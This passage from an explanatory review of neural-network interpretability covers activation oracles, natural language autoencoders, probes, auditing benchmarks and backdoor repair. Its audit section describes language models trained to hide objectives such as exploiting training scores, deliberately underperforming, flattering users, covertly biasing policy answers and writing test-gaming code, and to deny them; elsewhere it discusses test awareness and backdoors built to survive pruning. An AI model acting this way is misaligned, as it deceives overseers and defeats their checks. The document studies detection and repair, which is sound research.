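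Teaching grandmasters with puzzles is the clearest case of training people to read a pattern instead of changing the pattern, although practice with the puzzles could explain part of any improvement. It also shows that "readable" can mean that people can recognise a pattern or that they can describe it. A grandmaster who finds the right move in new positions has learned to recognise a pattern, whether or not they can put it into words. Recognition would be enough to predict where a feature appears.

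Chess is an unusually favourable case because grandmasters already know most of the related concepts and can practise on positions where AlphaZero supplies a move. The participants in the adversarial image studies had no comparable training, so those studies don't show whether months of practice would make the patterns recognisable.

### New words and models that translate

If people lack a word for a concept, they can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed new vocabulary for talking about concepts that models have and people don't. A new word might help with a familiar pattern that has no name. For a pattern nobody can recognise, it has the same limits as the label "pattern 17" in the earlier example.

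A more ambitious option is to have a model do the reading. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. They take an activation v from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token near the start of its layers:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h, which lets the oracle handle activations from different sources. The oracle then answers a written question, such as whether the original text was positive. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activation came from.

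Researchers checked the oracle's answers on models with planted secrets. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle was given activations from conversations that didn't contain the word, and it named the word correctly 21% of the time. The best earlier interpretability method was correct 4% of the time. On another test, in which a model followed hidden instructions, the gap was smaller (59% versus 52%).

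An oracle could appear to succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models that had learned facts about fictional people. The text gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to supply details such as their favourite food. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle was therefore recovering some information that wasn't in the text, but it was usually wrong. It also tended to answer even when it had little information, because it hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

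These tests show that an oracle can sometimes find hidden information in activations when ordinary words can express it, such as the word "moon" in a model that has learned not to say it. The oracle's training questions also have answers in ordinary language, so they give it no examples of concepts that lack a name. The recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the oracle activations from every layer, but still trains it on questions about users and on predicting text.

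Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need an answer key for training. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) gives the score that training tries to increase:

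reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Here h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the explanation, and ĥ(z) is the activation rebuilt from z. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

Anthropic tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor that could read the explanations identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that caused it. Without the explanations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

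But the explanations sometimes invent details. According to one, the text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Anthropic could catch that error by checking the text, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. For example, on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations, the explanations suggested that a Claude model was aware it was being tested. The difference is some evidence of awareness, but the explainer might have inferred from the activations that the text looked like a test, even if the model made no use of that fact.

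Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation. Suppose the copy that writes explanations wrote "a poem about the sea" whenever an activation came from a tax form. The copy that reconstructs activations could learn to turn that phrase into the correct activation, so the pair would score well with a false explanation. Training starts from sensible summaries and penalises large departures from that starting point, which makes such an extreme code unlikely but doesn't rule out smaller falsehoods.

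*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result by Chalnev in which explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear classifiers that read the activations directly were better than the explainer at sorting them into categories. The explanations were distinctive enough to pick out an activation, but the explainer was not the best way to find out what the activation represented.

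Better checks test the individual claims in an explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim is true of the activation, and compares the original reconstructor with one trained independently. If an explanation works only with the original reconstructor, it may be written in a code that only that reconstructor can decode. A stronger test for an unreadable pattern would be to use the explanation to predict which new inputs activate the pattern and what happens when it is removed. An explanation that passed would be useful even if it missed some of what the pattern means.

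### Must everything a network uses have a description?

The dense latents might suggest that every pattern has a readable description that researchers only need to find. One version of this view, the strong feature hypothesis, holds that a network does all its work with features that lie along directions, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself. If both claims are true, a large enough dictionary with accurate labels would describe the whole network.

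Researchers have found many directions with clear meanings. This supports the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions, but it doesn't show that they represent everything that way. One part of the strong hypothesis could also be true without the other. A network could work entirely with directions, some of which stand for things that make sense only inside the calculation, like the counter a computer program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. Someone who looked only at the program's inputs and outputs might never learn what the counter is for. The latents that switch topics and those that steer attention look like examples of such directions, because their meaning depends on how the rest of the model uses them.

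The other difficulty is that some of a network's knowledge may not be represented by any feature. AlphaZero sometimes chooses one move over another because a long search through possible continuations gave it a better result. The choice is easy to observe, but the reason may not be stored in any unit or direction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Some tacit knowledge seems unavoidable, because a system that looked up an explicit rule for every action would also need rules for applying those rules, and would eventually have to act without one.

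A larger dictionary does not guarantee better understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with nine latents could give each combination its own label, such as "red circle", and every label would be correct. But the list would hide the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately. With enough latents, a dictionary could give each training example its own latent.

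A network's weights and arithmetic completely describe everything it does, but nothing guarantees that there is always a description short enough for a person to follow. The objections to the strong feature hypothesis show that some patterns could lack a readable description, but they don't show that any particular pattern does.

### What is still unreadable

More than half of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied in language models remain unexplained. One pair of these follows the direction along which the layer's activations vary most, so the unexplained features aren't all rare or minor. The latents that Liu and Deng couldn't match to coherent tokens are less clearly unexplained, since many may have a readable topic or a role in attention.

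In image classifiers, the faint alterations that helped networks recognise real photographs are still the best candidates for patterns that people cannot perceive. Adversarial training makes networks rely on them less, but it doesn't explain them. The studies with human participants mostly concern patterns that people can see. Nobody has separated the alterations in a real classifier into a full set of recognisable parts.

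It is too early to call any of these patterns permanently unreadable. The position latents looked meaningless in excerpts until somebody compared their activations with the distance from the last full stop. A failed attempt to describe a pattern rules out only the descriptions that were tried, but an engineer may have to work on a failing model before anyone finds the right description.

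## Can a failure be diagnosed without naming the feature behind it?

An engineer who has examples of a failure can often trace its cause by measuring how much each unit contributes to the wrong answers, without knowing what any unit detects. Diagnosis is harder when nobody yet knows how the model fails, because the investigator needs some idea of what to look for. A readable feature can provide that idea, but in a large comparison from 2026, tools for reading a model's internal features mostly helped less than tools that got the model to produce more varied text.

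### Scoring units by their effect

Suppose an image classifier labels some photographs of huskies as wolves. An engineer can measure the failure on each photograph with a number m, such as the score for "wolf" minus the score for "husky". The model prefers the wrong answer whenever m is above zero. For a unit with activation a, the engineer sets a to zero, runs the rest of the network again and records the change:

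Δm = m(a set to 0) − m(a unchanged)

If m falls from 1.5 to −0.1, the change is −1.6 and the model now ranks "husky" higher. Each unit's score is the average change in m over all the failing photographs, and the units with the most negative scores contribute most to the failure. The calculation uses only activations and outputs, so it works as well for a unit that seems to respond to static as for one that detects snow.

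This takes a separate run for every unit, or 16,384 runs per input for an autoencoder like the one Kim and colleagues studied. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient ∂m/∂a, which is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. If m kept changing at that rate all the way down to a = 0, the total change would be

Δm ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.8, the estimate is −1.6. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every unit. The engineer can use the estimates to shortlist units and then ablate only those.

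The estimate can be badly wrong if m doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a until a reaches 1, then stays level. If a is 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although ablating the unit would lower m by 1. Ablation measures this effect correctly but can miss redundant units. If two units carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever is stronger, ablating either one alone changes nothing. Ablating units in groups can reveal such pairs, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

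In a classifier's final layer the estimate is exact, because the score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made this sum short enough to inspect. They kept the features of a trained ResNet-50 but refitted the final layer, adding a penalty on its weights β to the usual error:

penalty = λ [(1 − α) Σβ² / 2 + α Σ|β|]

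The Σ|β| term drives most weights to exactly zero, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α the balance between the two terms. The new layer used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. For over 30% of the images that this network got wrong, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer, and a program can find that feature from the weights and activations alone.

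Ordinary final layers base their decisions on more features than refitted ones do. When Wong and colleagues restricted the original layer to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, its accuracy was 58.5%. When they used only the remaining features, it was 55.2%. The refitted layer's accuracy was 69.8% and 10.8% in the same two tests. A failure in an ordinary network may therefore have many small causes, and a shortlist of the top few features could leave out most of them.

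### Detectors that need no names

The engineer also needs to know which other inputs will cause the failure. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a layer's activations h and estimates the probability p that an input belongs to a certain group:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 on labelled examples from the group and close to 0 on other examples. The weights define a direction in the layer, but nobody needs to know what else that direction might represent.

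In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well probes and sparse autoencoder latents detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests with a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing, and harmless requests that contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that weren't in the training examples.

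They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new kinds. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could fit them, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

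The team had expected the reverse, because they thought a detector limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. A probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations.

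Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. Detectors built from latents beat ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. They did better 19.6% of the time when they could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use the whole text. Latents gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

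A latent's description was also a poor guide to how well it worked as a detector. One latent identified examples related to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another had an accurate description, "mentions of living rooms", and scored 0.99 on English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

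Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a comment on Smith and colleagues' post that these comparisons are not a good test of sparse autoencoders. He wrote that even detectors built from a perfect dictionary of readable latents might not generalise much better than a probe. In his view, the experiments test whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how good the dictionary is. He also thinks a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody tries to understand the direction it finds. If he is right, these results are weaker evidence about the quality of latents than about how much an engineer can do without interpretability when labelled examples are available.

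Probes can show that a layer contains information about a failure, but not that the model uses it, so the engineer still has to test the cause by changing activations. A probe can also learn to detect something that only correlates with the failure in its training data. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. A probe could have learned the same shortcut. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probe, so a latent that people could read helped produce the probe that scored 0.999.

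Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A latent that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. They could have discovered this without an autoencoder, since an ordinary classifier run over 2.8 million tokens of other text also responded most strongly to punctuation. With either method, someone had to recognise the pattern. Testing the detector on texts from another source might have exposed a problem without anyone recognising the pattern, but it would not have shown what to correct.

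### Choosing features by their link to errors

Another approach postpones the description until a program has narrowed down the candidates. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a tool called Barlow that works this way. For each class of image, it ranks features by how much they reveal about whether the classifier will make a mistake:

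I(E; F) = H(E) − H(E | F)

Here E records whether the classifier got an image wrong, F is the feature's activation, and H measures uncertainty. The score is zero if knowing the activation doesn't help predict mistakes. Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest scores and uses them to split the images into groups with higher and lower error rates. An engineer sees what the important features look like only after this split. For each one, Barlow shows the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and altered images that exaggerate the feature.

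For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 got 30.9% of purse images wrong. The error rate was 41.8% among images where one feature's activation was below a certain level. These were about 47% of the purse images but accounted for 64% of the errors. The visualisations suggested that the feature was a buckle, and a random selection of the misclassified purses had no visible buckles. Activations and error rates were enough to find the group, but the idea of collecting more pictures of purses without buckles depended on interpreting the feature as a buckle.

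Singla and colleagues tested the tool on 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. Each looked at two sets of errors. Ten could describe the features in both sets, and the other four could do so in only one. Those four had trouble with features that combined several things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how a feature's appearance related to its activation. The participants also noticed surprising shortcuts. One concluded that the model was using a hair detector to recognise seat belts. Most said they would respond to the errors by collecting more data.

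The study probably makes the task look easier than it is, because crowd workers had already rated the features in each participant's first set as easy to describe. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool, and it didn't test whether the proposed remedies would have worked.

Another problem is that Barlow takes its features from a separate, adversarially trained network, because such a network's features are easier to visualise. The buckle feature therefore comes from a different network than the ordinary one that made the errors. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the features then describe the images and may not be part of what the failing model computes. The ordinary model might fail on purses without buckles because it relies on buckles, or because it relies on some unreadable texture that usually accompanies them. The practitioners didn't face this problem,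 since the model they inspected was itself adversarially trained.

The features did explain the ordinary model's failures less well on the simplest version of the test. Singla and colleagues looked within each class for a group of images that contained at least a fifth of the errors and had an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class average. Splitting each class by a single feature produced such a group for 98% of classes with the adversarially trained model and 60% with the ordinary one. This could mean that the ordinary model makes more mistakes for reasons that the readable features don't capture. But when the tool could split the images up to three times, the share was about 90% for both models, so most classes had at least one substantial group of errors that readable features could identify.

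### Finding a failure nobody has seen

All these methods start from known errors or at least labelled examples. A model that relies on a spurious feature may show no errors in testing, because the shortcut works on the test data too. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods would reveal the shortcut to a user who didn't know what it was. They planted artefacts in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried methods that highlight influential parts of an input, measure the model's sensitivity to a chosen concept, or list the training examples that mattered most.

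None of the explanation methods was effective when the user didn't know about the artefact in advance, and they did especially badly with artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the artefact. Blur is easy to describe once somebody has thought of it, so an explanation can fail to reveal a shortcut that people have a word for.

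*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective after all. It evaluates them by comparing their output for models that do and don't rely on a spurious feature. But an investigator with only one model has no version without the spurious feature to compare it with.

Wong and colleagues report a clearer success. They first tested whether people could understand the refitted final layer. Participants saw pictures of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three new images the network would rate highest for that class. Participants were right 63% of the time with the refitted layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing as before, they knew the answer in about 45% of trials with the refitted layer. Like Singla and colleagues, the team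 mostly displayed features from adversarially trained networks.

They then examined Debiased-BERT, a language model that flags toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained it because an earlier version treated the names of religions, nationalities and other groups as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues listed the words that activated the features counting against toxicity and found that 43% were about identity, so the retraining had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

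To confirm this, they appended "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had correctly flagged. The refitted model switched its classification to non-toxic 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the original. In this case, reading the features revealed a failure that nobody had noticed, and the test that confirmed it used only the model's outputs.

People could also see the cause of many of the network's mistakes on photographs. Wong and colleagues showed participants misclassified images, each with the main feature behind the wrong answer, but didn't tell them the labels. Participants judged the feature present in 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a random feature. In one image that the network mistook for maracas, the feature was red tips like those on many maracas in the training data. Ablation could have identified the feature without anyone looking at it, but nobody would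 have known from ablation alone to add pictures of maracas without red tips.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

A harder test is to train a language model to behave badly in some specific way, teach it not to admit this, and ask investigators to find out what it does. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scores used to train it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

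The teams may not have needed to read the model's features. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative in that exercise, and that he had lowered his estimate of how often interpretability beats simpler methods. But simpler methods don't always work. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could see only the models' outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

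Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

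The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the test it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
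| Text completion with varied prompts | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | The model writes the user's message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | The tool chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | An automatic testing program supplies reports of unusual conversations | 30.9% |
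| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's activations towards those for honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools have a second language model write many different prompts, and don't use the activations of the model under investigation. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without the second model's prompts, the agent never used text completion.

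Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. The average success rate was 22% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat there by more than about two points.

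Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models gave answers that were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with access to latents. It saw descriptions of latents about AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. But text completion and prefilling with varied prompts each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, the question-answering models built by Karvonen and colleagues, succeeded in 14.

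In other cases the agent had a readable clue and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. It also misread clues from behaviour. When reports from the testing program described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for flattery. A better agent might do more with the same clues, so the low scores for latents may partly reflect the agent's limits.

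*AuditBench* can't show how much unreadable features hinder diagnosis. All 14 behaviours have short descriptions, because the researchers had to write them down before training the models. They also had a language model discard, as probable noise, parts of the autoencoder's output where the active latents didn't share a theme, so an unreadable latent was unlikely to reach the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model, which would make their models easier to audit than ones whose problems arose on their own.

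### Unknown features and unreadable ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a more favourable case for sparse autoencoders in *Position*. They argue that the negative results mostly come from tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, in which the researcher names a concept in advance. Ordinary methods are good at such tasks. In their view, a sparse autoencoder's advantage is that it produces a long list of concepts nobody had to specify, and a researcher can then select those that predict an outcome.

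The main example in *Position* is a method for finding out what makes readers click on news headlines, developed by Movva and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Position*. The method trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives did, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach has uncovered problems in data used to train language models, including a tendency for human judges to prefer toxic responses.

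Peng and colleagues also point out that unreliable latents can be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent described as "surprise" responds to only half of the surprising headlines. A researcher can still label the headlines for surprise directly and test whether surprise predicts clicks, but a detector built from the latent would miss half of the surprising headlines.

That protects against false leads, but it doesn't help when the dictionary has no latent for the cause of a failure. The researcher then has nothing to test and no sign that anything is missing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real models may not resemble the artificial data, but the result is a reason not to assume the list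 of latents is complete.

The audits also suggest that a simple division between known and unknown concepts is wrong. Finding a model's hidden behaviour is a discovery task, but sparse autoencoders added little to it in *AuditBench*. Researchers disagree about how useful latents are for discovery. Smith and colleagues have cut back their research on sparse autoencoders, but still expect these tools to be useful for exploring mysterious failures. They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone. Marks said he wasn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious features, and sees more promise in using it to remove known ones.

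Peng and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to features that people can't read. They use "unknown concept" to mean one that the researcher couldn't have named in advance but may well understand once it comes up, like surprise in headlines. Their method depends on describing the selected latents. If the latent that best predicts a failure has no coherent description, the researcher can still measure and ablate it, but the only hypothesis to test on new data is that it will keep predicting the failure.

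### Where a description is still necessary

Someone must always describe the failure well enough to tell wrong behaviour from right, but the feature behind it needs a description only for some purposes. With a set of failing examples, an engineer can use ablation to locate the responsible units and train a probe to catch similar inputs, without knowing what those units detect. The evidence is good for detection, where probes have outperformed human-readable latents in most comparisons. It is weaker for locating causes, because a failure may be spread over many units or involve backup mechanisms that ablation misses.

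Without a description of a feature, it is hard to predict what the feature will do on inputs unlike the examples. Effect scores could show that the chest X-ray unit discussed earlier causes false alarms at one hospital, but not whether it would cause them at others. To find that out, the engineer has to collect images from many sources and compare the error rates.

When there are no failing examples, a readable feature is mainly useful as a source of guesses that the engineer can test on the model's behaviour. *AuditBench* suggests that varied prompts are often a better source. They work well if the failure shows up in a reasonable share of outputs, as many of the planted behaviours did. But they may never trigger a backdoor that responds only to a rare input. If the units that detect that input are also unreadable, the engineer has no failing example to trace and no feature description to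 follow.

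## Can a failure be repaired by changing a unit nobody can describe?

Engineers can often remove a failure by changing units that nobody can describe. But they can know which unit causes a failure without knowing whether removing that unit would improve the model overall.

Suppose a classifier decides whether an image shows a certain object. It uses a unit r that detects a readable cue and a unit u that detects an unreadable one, and each outputs either 0 or 1. The classifier answers yes when

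2r + 3u − 2.5 > 0

An engineer tests it on 100 images, half of which show the object.

| Correct answer | r | u | Images | Left side of the rule | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 45 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | No (wrong) |
| No | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes (wrong) |
| No | 0 | 0 | 45 | −2.5 | No |

The classifier gets 90% right. Scoring units by their effect, as in the previous section, would identify u as the cause of the five false alarms, because setting u to zero lowers their total from 0.5 to −2.5. The five missed objects wouldn't reveal the problem, because u is already zero for them.

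If the engineer sets u to zero on every image, the total never rises above −0.5, so the classifier always answers no and its accuracy falls to 50%. This happens because the constant of −2.5 is too low without u's contribution. If the engineer also raises the constant to −1, the classifier relies on r alone and its accuracy is 100%. Setting u to its average of 0.5 instead of zero has the same effect as raising the constant to −1, because it adds 1.5 to every total.

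Now suppose that 10 of the first 45 images lack the readable cue, so r is 0 and u is 1. The original classifier still scores 90%, with five false alarms and five missed objects. The repaired one also scores 90%, with no false alarms and 10 missed objects. If the object were a tumour, the repair might well be a mistake. But u has the same effect on the false alarms in both versions of the example, so the engineer can't tell whether to remove u just by locating it.

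In the second version, it is better to keep u and change only the constant to −1. The classifier then answers yes if either cue is present and scores 95%. In the first version this change also gives 95%, which is worse than removing u. Labelled images are enough to choose between the repairs, so nobody has to know what u detects. But the test set has to contain the images on which the repairs differ. Without those 10 images, removing u would look like a perfect repair.

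### Pruning backdoors

Removing units is well suited to repairing backdoors, because the units that detect the trigger may do nothing useful. Pruning (permanently deleting units) can work even when the engineer has no input that sets off the backdoor and no description of the units that detect it.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this in *Fine-Pruning* on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech recogniser classify each spoken digit as the next one up, and a sticky note made a third network misclassify traffic signs.

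One defense against backdoors measures the average activation of each unit in a network's last convolutional layer on ordinary inputs, then deletes the least active units first. Units that respond only to a backdoor's trigger are almost inactive on ordinary inputs, so they tend to be deleted before the units that ordinary inputs depend on. In tests, by the time accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen by about 4%, the attack's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The method was imprecise, because the backdoors kept working until 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone.

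An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. In a face recogniser, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor into units that ordinary inputs also use, then added inactive units as decoys. Pruning removed the decoys first, and accuracy on ordinary faces fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

They therefore combined pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone barely changes units that are inactive on clean data, but pruning deletes those units. Fine-tuning can then change the units that the backdoor shares with ordinary inputs. The table shows the results for the original backdoors.

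| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning | Attack success, no repair | Attack success, fine-tuning only | Attack success, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8%, 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 99.0%, 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9%, 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Against the attacker who expected pruning, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop completely because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

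Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, chose units by how easily a small push can make them cause errors. A unit normally multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, adds an offset b and applies a function σ. They changed the weights and the offset by small fractions δ and ξ:

h = σ((1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

Wu and Wang searched for small changes to all units at once that most increased the network's errors on clean images. Backdoored networks failed more easily than a normal one, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target label, even though no image contained the trigger. Their explanation is that a small change can activate a backdoor unit that would otherwise stay inactive. They then looked for a set of units whose deletion would keep errors low both with and without these changes.

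This took only 500 clean images because the tested network has 4,810 units but 11 million weights. The table compares the method with others on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over six kinds of backdoor.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
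| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate removed most of the backdoors without singling out any units, but it lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Choosing units therefore helped mainly by limiting the damage to the network's other performance. Some individual results were worse than the averages. Fine-pruning left one of the six backdoors working 65% of the time, and Wu and Wang's method reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 points on another.

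These repairs work without descriptions because removing a unit that detects only an attacker's trigger loses nothing, as with u in the first version of the example. But a useful unit that detects a rare but genuine kind of object could also stay silent on 500 ordinary images, and deleting it might hardly change the average accuracy. Liu and colleagues didn't have to recognise the triggers to remove the backdoors, but the triggers were patterns that people can see or hear. Their experiments therefore don't show that pruning works equally well on natural failures caused by patterns people can't perceive.

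### Searching for better weights

Deleting a unit is crude, since the unit may be useful but have too much influence. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes Arachne, a tool that instead searches for new values for a few weights. It considers only the weights leading to the output layer. For each one, it measures how strongly a small change would affect the error on the failing inputs and how much the weight contributes to the output. It keeps the weights that no other candidate beats on both measures.

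Arachne then tries many sets of new values for these weights and scores each set by

fitness = (N_fixed + 1) / (L_fail + 1) + (N_kept + 1) / (L_ok + 1)

N_fixed is the number of failing inputs that the network now gets right, and N_kept is the number of previously correct inputs that it still gets right. L_fail and L_ok are the network's errors on these two groups, and also reflect how far each answer is from being right. In the earlier example, the second term would penalize removing u for the 10 newly missed objects, if the engineer had included some of those images.

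Arachne reduced the most common type of mistake in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%. Sohn and colleagues found that its repairs disturbed other behaviour less than retraining did, and they suggest using it to patch a network until someone can retrain it.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to all hidden layers with a method called CARE. CARE ranks units by how much the unwanted behaviour changes, on average, when the engineer sets a unit's value, a measure similar to the effect scores in the previous section. It then searches for new weights for the 10% of units with the largest effects. If it can't find a repair, or if the repair reduces accuracy too much, it reports failure.

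CARE reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to under 1%. It also improved fairness by an average of 61.91%, and Sun and colleagues report that the repairs preserved accuracy. One of their examples is a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, and the repair had to reduce that to at most 1 point. An engineer can make this repair without describing any of the units, but somebody has to choose the measure of fairness and how large a difference to allow.

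Changing a unit can show that it causes the network's answer, but not that the pattern the unit detects is a sound reason for that answer, as the two versions of the example show. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), an overview of this kind of work, recommends causal methods because they can separate spurious correlations from genuine causes, a claim that is too strong for repairs to individual units. It also argues that fine-tuning, pruning and adversarial training rely mainly on statistical correlations and often produce repairs that don't generalise.

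### Retraining the last layer

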